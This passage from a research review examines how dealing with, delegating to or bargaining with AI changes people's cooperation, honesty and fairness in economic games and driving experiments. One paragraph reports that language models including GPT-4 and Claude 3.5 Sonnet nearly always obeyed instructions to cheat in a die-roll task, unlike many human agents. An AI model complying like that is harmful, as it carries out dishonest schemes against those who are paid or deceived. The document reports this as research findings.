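| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 87.7% | 77.8% |
| 2b, a year after it | 521 | 84.4% | 74.2% |
| 3, with unfairness about time instead of money | 1,004 | 77.4% | 64.0% |

Punishment was much more common in the later experiments than in the first, probably because the costly option now also rewarded a player who had been fair. The later experiments therefore measure a mixture of punishing one person and helping another. But the gap appeared every time, ranging from 7 to 13 percentage points, and it was just as large after people had had a year to get used to ChatGPT. In the third experiment it also carried over from one kind of decision to another, so simple repetition is an unlikely explanation.

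Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed the AI less than they blamed a human for the same unfair treatment, and they argue that this weakened the desire to punish injustice in general. People may have shown similar tolerance in the first game of Harrell and Traeger's Study 1. By round 7, they cooperated more with a bot that always defected than with a supposed human who did the same, though some may just have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating. The experiments that Dolan describes fit this account less well, because people there paid to punish unfair machines as often as unfair people.

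The name "AI-induced indifference" is stronger than the evidence supports. Zhang and colleagues compared an unfair AI with an unfair human, so the human may have made people angrier and more eager to punish the next offender, while the AI had no effect. The study also had no fair or neutral AI for comparison, as Harrell and Traeger point out, so the effect could come from dealing with any AI. Punishment sometimes leaves groups worse off, so less of it is not always a loss.

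### Shops and workplaces

Studies closer to everyday life have also found that people help others less after dealing with machines, though not consistently. NTU Singapore's *Could AI Be Making Us Less Kind?* (2026) describes experiments by Sharon Ng and colleagues on automated shops, hotels and restaurants. People who used these services were less willing to donate or volunteer than people served by human staff. They felt less connected to others, which explained the difference better than any sense of threat did.

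The gap largely disappeared when the researchers first reminded people of their own relationships, and it also disappeared when people imagined shopping with family or friends. This fits the idea that people miss the human contact, rather than learning something bad from the machine. However, the gap also disappeared when the researchers presented the technology as meant to make customers' lives easier, even though this added no human contact.

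At work, a machine may manage people instead of working alongside them. TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024) describes a field experiment in which about 1,000 gig workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated half of them, and a person did the same for the rest. When the researchers then asked the workers for advice to pass on to others, those managed by the algorithm gave about 20% less, and their advice was worse. Their slogans were about as good as the other group's, so a company that checked only the slogans would have missed the difference.

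The experiment is part of the research that Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues report in *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, which covers five preregistered studies and 3,153 people. In one study, people told about a manager who used an algorithm were less motivated to help if the algorithm evaluated performance, but not if it planned schedules. Using an algorithm is therefore not enough by itself to lower motivation. Workers may object to being judged by a machine, and no machine judged the players in the prisoner's dilemma.

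Results from longer exposure are less negative. In *No Person Is an Island*, Tang, Koopman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 120 estate agents in Indonesia either to use AI as much as possible for three working days or not to use it at all. Colleagues then rated how helpful each agent had been. The AI users got slightly higher ratings, but the difference could easily be due to chance (a correlation of 0.12).

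The AI users also felt lonelier and wanted company more. Participants who wanted more company helped more, so Tang and colleagues conclude that AI use increased helping by making people want company. But the experiment did not randomly vary the desire for company, and sociable people may be more helpful anyway. It is safer to conclude that three days of heavy AI use did not noticeably reduce helping, though a study of 120 people could miss a moderate drop.

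Unlike the strangers in Harrell and Traeger's games, colleagues know one another, will meet again and can return a favour. Helping a colleague can also give a lonely worker company, which cooperating in an anonymous game does not. The German researchers' survey of transport and logistics workers supports this, since regular contact with other workers weakened the link between algorithmic management and unhelpfulness.

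In the study with the longest delay, Tang and colleagues asked 166 engineers in Taiwan how much they worked with AI, then had coworkers rate the engineers' helpfulness two weeks later. AI use and helpfulness were barely related (a correlation of 0.10), but the engineers had not been randomly assigned to use AI, so this is weak evidence about cause. In the experiments, researchers measured helping or cooperation during AI use or soon after it. To find out whether a spillover lasts, they would need to bring people back the next day to play with someone new.

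### Why the mixed groups showed no carry-over

Mutzner and colleagues found no sign that an AI in the group changed how people played the follow-up prisoner's dilemma, but their study could easily have missed an effect like the one in Harrell and Traeger's Study 2. A study of that size, with one choice per person, would detect a fall in cooperation from 50% to 43% only about a fifth of the time. Harrell and Traeger's Study 2 had about nine times as many people and recorded ten choices from each. A spillover as large as the one in their Study 1 would probably have shown up in Mutzner and colleagues' mixed groups, which is another reason to rely on Study 2.

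People in the mixed groups also had less contact with AI to carry over, because they had two human partners as well, while Harrell and Traeger's participants dealt only with the bot in the first game. If the AI had a third of the influence of a sole partner, a 7-point drop would shrink to between 2 and 3 points. If the label spillover comes from a lack of human contact, it might not occur in a mixed group at all.

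Because players in the mixed groups saw only the total contribution, the AI's strategy had little chance to affect how they treated the next person. Their partner in the follow-up game also came from the same group, so they already had ten rounds of evidence about how its members behaved. People have less evidence about a stranger, so habits from the last encounter may influence them more.

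## Machines that act on a person's behalf

A machine can also affect cooperation by taking over part of what a person does, without being a separate player. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, had pairs of people drive small robot cars towards each other. Drivers stopped taking turns to give way when the cars had automatic steering, but kept taking turns when the cars had automatic braking. Some experiments have found that people cooperate more when they hand over a whole decision to a machine in advance, while others have found that they cheat more.

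### Two cars on one road

The 300 participants sat at home in the United States and steered the cars by watching video from onboard cameras. The two cars in each pair started at opposite ends of a single road, and each driver had 30 seconds to reach the other end. The bonus for a round started at $1.50 and fell by about 5 cents a second. Drivers could leave the road to let the other car pass, but this cut their speed by 75%. If the cars crashed, neither driver earned anything for that round. Each pair played ten rounds.

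This is a version of Chicken. Suppose a driver who stays on the road earns 80 cents if the other swerves, and swerving costs 30 cents. If both swerve, each earns 50 cents. If they take turns swerving, each earns 80 cents in one round and 50 in the next, an average of 65. Taking turns is best for the pair, but one driver has to swerve first without knowing whether the other will swerve next time.

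Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once when it came close to the other car. Some had automatic steering, which swerved off the road at the last moment if the driver had not done so. Others had both or neither. Half the pairs could send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which appeared only when the sender's car was in the other driver's view. Both drivers in a pair had the same equipment and knew it. Fifteen pairs drove with each of the eight combinations of braking, steering and messaging.

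| Assistance | Rounds that were part of turn-taking, without messages | The same, with messages | How often drivers sent a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% | 42.3% |
| Braking | 7.3% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Steering | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% | 17.7% |

To take turns, one driver had to swerve early enough for the other to notice and drive on, and the other had to return the favour in a later round. Drivers were more likely to return the favour if they had exchanged messages.

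Automatic braking slowed the cars down, which helped one driver give way to the other. Without messages, this happened in 48.6% of rounds with braking, compared with 34.6% without assistance (p = 0.013). But braking did not significantly increase turn-taking or reduce crashes, and it made journeys slower.

With automatic steering, one driver gave way in only 4.7% of rounds. Drivers went faster, and in about 96% of cases they had not yet swerved when the car warned them of an obstacle. Both cars then usually swerved automatically at the same moment, so neither driver had done the other a favour. Automatic steering reduced crashes, which happened in 10.7% of rounds without assistance or messages.

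The exact rates of turn-taking are uncertain because each combination had few pairs. The 24.7% in the table is 37 rounds out of 150, and four pairs who took turns in nearly every round could account for all 37.

### Why drivers stopped taking turns

Automatic steering changed what drivers could earn. In the example above, suppose an automatic swerve costs 20 cents instead of the 30 that a manual one costs. A driver then earns more by staying on the road whatever the other driver does, getting 80 cents rather than 50 if the other swerves, and 60 rather than 50 if the other stays. The two would still earn more by taking turns, at 65 cents each. But if an automatic swerve costs only 10 cents, two drivers who both stay on the road earn 70 cents each, and taking turns is no longer worthwhile.

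The second case seems closer to what happened. Drivers with automatic steering earned more than those in any other condition, including the pairs who took turns, so they lost no money by giving up turn-taking. With messages available, they averaged 65.4 cents a round, compared with 55.8 cents for unassisted drivers. Shirado and colleagues describe the difference as a 14.7% "surcharge" that unassisted drivers paid for the chance to reciprocate, but those drivers never chose between the two kinds of car.

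The cars with both systems provide a better test of whether something of value was lost. They stopped once and then left the road slowly, so an automatic swerve cost drivers more than a manual one. Drivers could have earned more by taking turns, but when they could send messages, they did so in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 32.0% with braking alone. Steering assistance may therefore discourage reciprocity even when it would pay. One likely reason is that drivers who cannot crash head-on have less need to reach an understanding, and therefore less reason to communicate.

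Shirado and colleagues also report that purely self-interested driving rose from 13.6% of cases without assistance to 79.3% with automatic steering. The rise is partly due to their scoring method, which counted an automatic swerve as giving nothing to the other driver, so anyone who relied on the system looked self-interested, whatever they thought of the other person.

### After the steering was switched off

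In a supplementary experiment, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it. After losing it, they did not give way significantly more often than pairs who kept it (p = 0.826), and their speed and use of messages did not change much. Another 15 pairs gained automatic steering halfway through and changed their behaviour quickly. Since the two groups were the same size, the experiment would probably have detected an equally large change in the opposite direction among the pairs who lost it.

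The experiment might still have missed a slower recovery, because five rounds leave little time to establish a new pattern. The drivers also kept the same partner, so each had good reason to expect the other's behavior to continue. To find out whether automatic steering makes people less considerate in general, the researchers would have had to pair the drivers with new partners.

Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, compared real robot cars with virtual ones in an experiment with 240 people. Nobody with automatic steering took turns in either setting. Pairs who steered virtual cars themselves took turns in 15.3% of rounds without messages and 17.3% with them. The results for the real cars nearly match the earlier ones and may come partly from the same sessions, so the main new evidence comes from the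 virtual cars.

Drivers' comments suggest how automatic steering changed their view of the task. One driver who had it wrote, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver or how they performed." Drivers without it often wrote about "we", and one said, "We took turns staying on the road." Drivers with automatic steering were also more satisfied with their own driving, so they may not have felt they were missing anything.

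### Choosing a program to play instead

In the driving experiments, people kept control most of the time. Fernández Domingos and colleagues had some participants hand over an entire threshold game to a program. In this game, six players lose their money with 90% probability unless they jointly pay in enough. In one condition, participants chose among five programs. Three always paid a fixed amount, one paid only when the other players had paid little, and one paid only when the other players had paid a lot. In another condition, participants set their program's rules themselves. Nobody could change a program once the game had begun.

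Groups reached the target in 13 of 15 games when participants chose a program and in 7 of 8 when they set its rules, compared with 8 of 12 when people played directly. A difference this large between the combined program groups (20 of 23) and the all-human groups would arise by chance about one time in five.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the programs worked as commitment devices, which hold people to a plan they made earlier. Someone who plays directly may start generously and then stop because others seem to be taking advantage, while a program keeps following its rule. Most participants still said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had set the rules were more willing to delegate again.

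The mixed groups, where three people played directly alongside three programs that earlier participants had designed, succeeded no more often. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought humans had contributed more than the programs, when the programs had contributed very slightly more. This figure comes from only 15 people, but it suggests that people can blame a program for a failure that was not its fault.

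The benefit of delegation looks less certain in a larger experiment by some of the same researchers. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) placed 460 people in groups of four with a target of 80 units. People who programmed a delegate contributed in more rounds than people who played directly. But when players could choose among five amounts in each round, groups that played directly reached the target 91% of the time, and groups of delegates did so significantly less often (p = 0.001). With three amounts, groups of delegates contributed more but did not reach the target significantly more often.

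Delegates had trouble paying the exact amount needed. With three amounts, groups of delegates paid in an average of 91.8 units in their first game, almost 12 more than they needed. Participants could revise their programs after seeing the result, and in the second game the average fell to 79.9. Even with an average this close to the target, some groups may pay too much while others fall just short. A person who sees that the group is 2 units short in the last round can pay them, but a delegate will do so only if its owner planned for that situation.

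The smaller risk may also have mattered. Groups that missed the target lost their money only 50% of the time, so a group that contributed nothing kept an average of 20 units per person, the same as if each player had paid an equal share of the target. In the 2022 game, contributing nothing left an average of only 4 units, which made committing to a generous plan more valuable.

### Vehicles programmed in advance

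De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that people programmed autonomous vehicles to cooperate more than they themselves did when driving. The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers in computerized social dilemmas, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). De Melo and colleagues argue that this happens because immediate selfish rewards are less prominent in people's minds when they write a program than when they make each decision as it comes.

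In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch said the result surprised the researchers, who had expected AI representatives to make people more selfish, as human intermediaries sometimes do. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give away the least.

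Programming a machine seems to make people fairer because it makes them plan ahead. In another study by de Melo, also described by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, people were fairer when they programmed a machine, but they were just as fair when they wrote down in advance what they would do in each situation. The machine itself may therefore not be necessary.

### Delegation and cheating

Planning ahead does not always make people behave better. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them 1 cent for each point reported. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

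Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine in one of three ways. Two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, had very similar results.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

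Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating easier on the conscience. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to get it, whereas writing "report a six when the die shows a two" means knowingly asking for a lie.

The percentages measure honesty less precisely than they appear to. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been classed as honest about 14% of the time. For people choosing at random among the three sets of examples, the figure would have been 33%. The main results still held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead of these categories, so the scoring does not explain the whole effect.

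When another 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. They did not ask for significantly more from a machine than from a human agent (p = 0.12). When told to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused to do so, although they were paid to follow instructions. The language models, which dated from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly always complied. Warnings reduced the models' compliance but seldom eliminated it. The most effective warning was a strongly worded ban on cheating in that particular task.

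### Commitment, blame and returning favours

Commitment in advance helps explain the good results of delegation but is not enough to produce them, because it can hold people to selfish plans as well as generous ones. The people who gave instructions about die rolls also committed in advance. Planning a threshold game leads people to think about the danger that everyone holds back and the group fails, whereas planning how to report die rolls mainly draws attention to the higher pay for sixes, and no partner loses anything when someone lies.

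Participants in the threshold game could see the exact rules of the programs they chose, so they had little room to deny responsibility for what the programs did. The dial in the experiment by Köbis and colleagues made responsibility much easier to deny. If this explains the experiments' different results, people who could only tell a delegate to "protect my money" might contribute less in the threshold game than people who had to specify each payment. But vagueness cannot be the only reason for cheating, because honesty fell from 95% to 75% even when people had to write explicit rules. Perhaps writing a dishonest rule for a roll that has not happened yet feels less like lying than falsely reporting one that has.

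Whether people can still return favours depends on which decisions the machine takes over. In the driving experiments, automatic steering acted at the only moment when one driver could have done the other a favour. Drivers might well have taken turns if they could have set their cars to give way every second round, but they did not have that option. In the threshold game, people could program their delegates to return favours, but few did. Among those who set their own rules, about 10% made the program pay more when others had paid more, while 41% made it pay more when others had paid less.

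### When a partner hands over the decision

People also react to other people's use of AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five two-player games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for one player. That player still received the earnings, so anyone who treated ChatGPT badly cost a person money.

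Participants were less cooperative and less trusting when ChatGPT decided for their partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated when ChatGPT decided and 56% when the partner decided personally. In a trust game, 62% trusted their partner when ChatGPT decided, compared with 74% when a person did. Participants also made slightly lower bargaining offers when ChatGPT was involved. Across the games, these choices reduced players' expected earnings by 6%, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024).

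Selfishness cannot explain all of this. In a coordination game, where both players gained by making the same choice, 69% of players made the most popular choice when paired with a person, but only 60% did when paired with ChatGPT. Players probably found it harder to guess what ChatGPT would choose. Dvorak and colleagues also let some players answer seven questions about their personality so that ChatGPT could decide more as they would, but their partners treated ChatGPT no better.

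Many participants willingly delegated to ChatGPT, handing over 38% of their decisions when their partner would know and 41% when the partner would not. Partners generally considered delegation acceptable, and they were not significantly less generous towards people who had chosen to delegate than towards people whose decisions had been randomly assigned to ChatGPT.

The experiment may exaggerate the reaction to AI, because participants made two choices side by side, one for a human decision and one for ChatGPT's, which may have suggested that their answers should differ. Other participants, who could not tell who was deciding, made only one choice, and they treated their partners about as well as the first group treated people.

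### When others might be taking advice

Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, studied a less direct influence of AI. In their online experiment at the University of Bonn, people made all the decisions, but some were allowed to consult AI first. The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to consult it. Half knew the ban applied to their whole group, and half knew it did not.

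In a public goods game with four players and 20 tokens each, people contributed 9.5 tokens on average when nobody could use AI and 7.4 when others might, a fall of 22%. The same people then played a weakest-link game, in which each player divides 20 hours between a private project and a joint one. If *g* is a player's own number of hours in the joint project, that player earns

20 − g + 1.6 × (the lowest number of hours that anyone in the group puts in)

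If everyone puts in 20 hours, each earns 32, and if nobody puts in any, each earns 20. But any hours above the group's lowest number are wasted. When others might use AI, people put in an average of 10.4 hours, down 18% from 12.6. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted an increase, because good advice would point everyone towards the best outcome.

Both results are somewhat fragile. A rough two-sided test based on the published averages gives p-values of about 0.07 for the public goods game and 0.05 for the weakest-link game. The conditions also differed in more than the use of AI. People who knew that others might be exempt from a ban could have resented the unequal rules or felt at a disadvantage. They might have reacted similarly if the others had been allowed to consult a friend.

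The participants' beliefs may partly explain why they held back. In the public goods game, people expected others to give almost as much as before (7.3 tokens, down from 7.8), but their estimate of what others considered appropriate fell from 8.6 to 6.6. The possibility of AI advice thus seems to have weakened the injunctive norm more than the descriptive one. In the weakest-link game, people expected others to put in less. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI.

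About as many people as before were conditional cooperators, but they responded less strongly to what others gave. For each one-token increase in the others' average contribution, they added about 0.14 tokens less than conditional cooperators in groups without AI.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Dvorak and colleagues, who saw no drop in cooperation when people were unsure whether ChatGPT was deciding. However, all of their participants knew that AI was part of the experiment, including those dealing with a human decision. If that knowledge alone made people less cooperative, the comparison would not have shown it. The Bonn experiment could detect such an effect because it included groups in which nobody was allowed to use AI.

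Whether people are right to expect selfish advice from AI depends on the model. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models 100 times each how many of 20 tokens to contribute to the public good. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 cases and all 20 tokens in 54. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended contributing zero hours in 81 cases, while Gemini recommended all 20 hours in 95. People who know only that a partner may have asked an AI therefore can't infer much about what the partner will do.

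## Bargaining with players presented as AI

People who send an AI to bargain for them may get a worse deal just because the other parties see it as an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), people bargained in groups of three. All the players were human, but some were presented to the others as AI. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than players labelled human. Telling participants that the AI acted for a person did not clearly reduce the gap. But in several two-player experiments, people treated a machine better in at least some respects when a person could receive its earnings.

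### Three players and 12 points

The analysis covers 2,234 people in the United States, who played online in 776 groups. In each round, a group had 12 points to divide on a shared grid, where each cell stood for one possible split. Players proposed a split by moving to its cell and could not send messages. A deal became final once at least two players had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds. The third player could join them and collect their share of that split, but otherwise got nothing.

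Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and fell steadily to nothing over two minutes, so everyone gained by settling quickly. Groups kept the same members and labels for ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

Players saw a "Human" or "AI" label for each opponent but did not know their own label. About half the groups were told that the AI players were independent agents trained on human play. The rest were told that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent.

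### The gap in earnings

| Players labelled AI | Average earnings per round, labelled human | Average earnings per round, labelled AI | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5p | – | 80.5p |
| One | 88.2p | 65.9p | 80.8p |
| Two | 87.3p | 75.6p | 79.5p |
| All three | – | 76.8p | 76.8p |

Across the mixed groups, players labelled human earned 87.9 pence a round and players labelled AI earned 72.5 pence. The difference is 15.4 pence, or 0.44 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 19 pence in the main model. The last column shows that the labels mostly moved money from some players to others. In a public goods game, by contrast, when players give less because of a machine, the whole group earns less.

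The earnings gap was nearly twice as large when most players were labelled human (22.3 pence) as when most were labelled AI (11.7 pence). Two players labelled human can make a deal without the third, but when two players are labelled AI, every deal has to include at least one of them. Being outnumbered reduced earnings by more than the two gaps suggest: a lone player labelled AI earned about 15 pence less than the group's average, while each of two such players earned only about 4 pence less. In groups with two players labelled AI, most of the gap came from the player labelled human earning more than the average.

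Players labelled AI were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human. When they were included, they earned 87.3 pence on average, compared with 99.6. Godazgar and colleagues used these figures to divide the gap into two parts, weighting each difference by the average of the other quantity across the two labels:

- Worse terms: (99.6 − 87.3) × 85.9% ≈ 10.6 pence, or 71% of the gap
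- Exclusion: (88.2% − 83.5%) × 93.5 pence ≈ 4.4 pence, or 29% of the gap

A company that checked only how often its agent reached a deal would therefore miss most of the loss. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out. But the two parts of the loss are related, because a player can sometimes avoid exclusion by accepting less.

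Players labelled AI earned less even when all three players joined the deal, which happened in about 58% of final deals. In mixed groups, the gap in these deals was 11.7 pence (95% interval 7.3 to 16.1). The last player to join received about 2.6 points fewer than the first, presumably because the other two no longer needed a third vote. But players labelled AI were not noticeably more likely to join last, and they still received about half a point less after accounting for joining order. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

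### Where the missing points went

The difference was already there in each player's first proposal of a round. The table shows the average first proposals of players labelled human, and the last column shows what remained of the 12 points.

| Opponents | Offered to each human | Offered to each AI | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 3.02 | – | 5.96 |
| One of each | 3.33 | 2.39 | 6.28 |
| Two AIs | – | 2.50 | 7.00 |

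When an AI replaced one of two human opponents, proposers offered it 0.63 points less than they offered a human in that position. They kept about half of the difference and offered the rest to the remaining human. Proposers who faced two AIs kept about one point more than those who faced two humans. These comparisons are between different groups, but they suggest that people favoured both themselves and other humans.

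Players labelled AI were people who did not know how the others saw them, and they made similar proposals, offering 3.23 points to a human and 2.58 to an AI when they faced one of each. Older participants distinguished less between human and AI opponents. On average, people under 30 offered humans 0.86 points more than AIs, while people aged 50 or over offered humans 0.47 more.

A proposer who moves a point from an AI to a human loses nothing, so even a mild preference can affect the offer. This may help explain why the gap is larger than the average gap of 0.09 standard deviations that Zhou and colleagues found for strategic games with one partner.

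### Predictions that did not clearly hold

Godazgar and colleagues expected people to keep more for themselves in two-player deals with an AI than in those with a human. People kept 5.37 points with an AI and 5.26 with a human, and the main model estimated that they kept 0.18 points more with an AI (95% interval −0.03 to 0.39). This difference would have been significant on the planned one-sided test (p = 0.044), but it was not on the stricter two-sided test the researchers applied (p = 0.089). The difference in money was not significant on either test. The result is therefore inconclusive, and it excludes the three-player deals, which were the majority.

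The prediction that people would prefer human partners held only in part. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each label, they made 62.9% of their two-player deals with the one labelled human. For players labelled AI, the figure was 52.8%, which is compatible with no preference. Because both players have to agree to a deal, these figures do not show who chose whom. *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence that people avoid AI. In that study, people gave up money to avoid bargaining with an AI.

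The earnings gap was similar whether the AI was described as an independent agent (16.0 pence) or as someone's delegate (14.8 pence). But the 95% interval for the change runs from 8.4 pence smaller to 6.9 pence larger, so describing the AI as a delegate might have halved the gap or increased it by nearly half. A test of whether the change was small enough to ignore narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

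The gap also showed no clear trend over the ten rounds, but the data do not establish that it would last. The interval for the trend ranges from the gap shrinking by about 11 pence between the first and last rounds to it growing by about 4 pence. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, people learned to prefer the AI agents, but those agents were more generous than people. Here the supposed AIs were people, so experience could at most have taught participants to treat both labels alike.

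### What the false labels can show

Because people played every position without knowing their own labels, the gap must come from how others responded to the labels. The gap includes indirect effects, such as when a player who keeps receiving poor offers starts to demand less.

The experiment cannot show how well a real AI would do. A real agent might make proposals faster or hold out longer for a good deal. Its owner would also know that others saw it as an AI, and could change the agent's strategy to compensate.

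The experiment also does not show why people offered less. They may have cared less about an AI's earnings, or they may have expected an AI to accept a smaller share. A proposer who expected this could make a low offer without ill will, and would presumably offer more if the AI kept refusing.

Only 9.2% of participants said afterwards that they had doubted the AI labels, so disbelief probably hid little of the effect. A bigger concern is that about 31% of the people who joined a group are missing from the analysis, mostly because they dropped out. The researchers do not report whether this happened more often under one label.

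### Alternating offers with a real AI

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, used a real AI agent, based on GPT-5.4. They had 78 people at the University of Osaka play ten rounds of a game in which two players divide 100 points. Player 1 makes an offer, which player 2 can accept or reject. If player 2 rejects it, they make a counteroffer. If player 1 rejects that, they make a final offer. If player 2 rejects the final offer, both get nothing. With each new stage, points lose 40% of their value for player 1 and 60% for player 2.

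To find out what two purely selfish players would do, we can work backwards:

1. In the last stage, player 1 can keep almost all 100 points, which by then are worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.
2. In the second stage, player 2 therefore has to offer 60 points, worth 60 × 0.6 = 36 to player 1. Player 2 keeps 40 points, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
3. In the first stage, player 1 therefore needs to offer only 16 points.

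Almost nobody offered so little. The table compares three conditions with 26 people in each.

| Opponent | Average opening offer by people | Opening offers below 50 that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| AI whose points went to nobody | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| AI whose points might go to a participant | 38.3 | 97.6% |

People offered less to the AI than to another person, whether or not someone might receive the AI's points. But they were more willing to accept an unequal offer when someone might receive those points.

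The AI nearly always opened by offering 40 points. Rejecting this offer could not earn a person more, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 to them in the next stage. A person who understood this would reject the offer only to punish the AI or to protest, and few people rejected it when that might also cost another participant money.

Fu, Hanaki and Wang suggest that the first player's strong position outweighed any concern for the person who might benefit. A simpler explanation is that players cared about the total that people earn. Rejecting an offer usually destroys money, while offering an extra point only moves it from one person to another, so someone who cares about the total has a reason to accept a poor offer but no reason to make a more generous one.

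The evidence about the beneficiary is weaker than the percentages make it appear. Each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI agent had earned against someone else. The instructions explained how this rule affected participants' own pay, but left them to infer that their choices could affect another person's. Anyone who wrongly thought they might be paid their own opponent's earnings would have had a selfish reason to accept offers, although most participants reportedly understood the rule. There were also only 18 rejections in one condition and 3 in the other. The simple test comparing the acceptance rates treats every choice as independent, although each person responded to about five opening offers.

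### What people think an AI delegate should do

People may also hold an AI delegate's own offers to stricter standards than a person's. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used Krupka and Weber's rating task to ask 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various choices were. Some participants rated choices made by a person, and others rated the same choices made by a language model on a person's behalf.

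In the first experiment, a person or a model divided £10 with someone who had no say. Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice in both cases. But they rated 8 of the 11 possible splits, including the equal one, as less appropriate when a model made them. For the equal split, the gap was about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, a little under a third of the distance between neighbouring answers. Since participants rated even a fair split lower when a model made it, they probably object partly to leaving the decision to a model at all.

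The second experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Participants thought it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than one from a person, but they thought it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half the money if it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people see such an offer as unfair to the person the model represents. Participants had no clear objection to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf.

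These ratings concern what a model does, not how others should treat it, so they cannot explain why people offered less to players labelled AI. They also cannot show whether having a human beneficiary helps, because every model in the study acted for someone.

### Whether a human beneficiary earns a machine better treatment

Several other experiments test whether it matters that a person receives the machine's earnings. When von Schenk and colleagues had people choose between two ways of dividing money, participants made the less selfish choice about 30% of the time with a person and about 24% of the time with a machine whose earnings went to a person. When nobody received the machine's earnings, they made it between 9% and 13% of the time. Having a human beneficiary closed about two thirds of the gap between this last case and playing with a person.

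In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) found that people generally treated algorithms and humans alike in the ultimatum game. But people were willing to give up more money when a person received the algorithm's earnings. This agrees with von Schenk and colleagues' result and with how people responded to offers in the Osaka experiment, but not with the offers they made there.

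However, people can bargain harder with an AI even when its earnings go to a person. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, the money always went to a person, but participants offered about 6% less in the ultimatum game when ChatGPT would respond for that person. They also demanded slightly more when ChatGPT made the offer.

Godazgar and colleagues may have found no clear benefit because their two descriptions of the AI were too similar. The descriptions in their three-player game differed in whether the AI acted for someone, but did not specify who would be paid. Some participants may have assumed that a person would benefit in both cases, or not thought about it in either. Von Schenk and colleagues and Fu, Hanaki and Wang each included a condition in which participants knew that nobody would receive the machine's earnings.

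Having a third player may also affect how much people give to a machine's owner. In a two-player game, someone who gives the owner less usually keeps the money, but in a group of three they can give it to another person who is openly taking part. Even people who care about the owner may slightly prefer the person they are playing with, and acting on that preference costs them nothing.

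## How AI negotiators themselves behave

People can take advantage of an AI negotiator only if it makes concessions. Language models sometimes give away most of the money and sometimes keep nearly all of it, and the same model can do either, depending on its instructions or the game. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that two models from 2024 conceded more in their offers than people did. But newer models nearly always defect in one-shot dilemmas when told to maximize their own points.

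### A market in coloured chips

Qian and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, had 216 people trade chips in groups of three. Games used two, three or four colours, and each player started with ten chips of each. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1. On each turn, one player offered chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two each accepted or refused. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random. Everyone made three offers, and people were paid for the value they gained.

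Suppose Ann values blue chips at 20 cents and Ben values them at 90 cents. Ann could offer two blue chips at several prices.

| Ann asks for | Ann gains | Ben gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 green chip | $0.10 | $1.30 | $1.40 |
| 2 green chips | $0.60 | $0.80 | $1.40 |
| 3 green chips | $1.10 | $0.30 | $1.40 |

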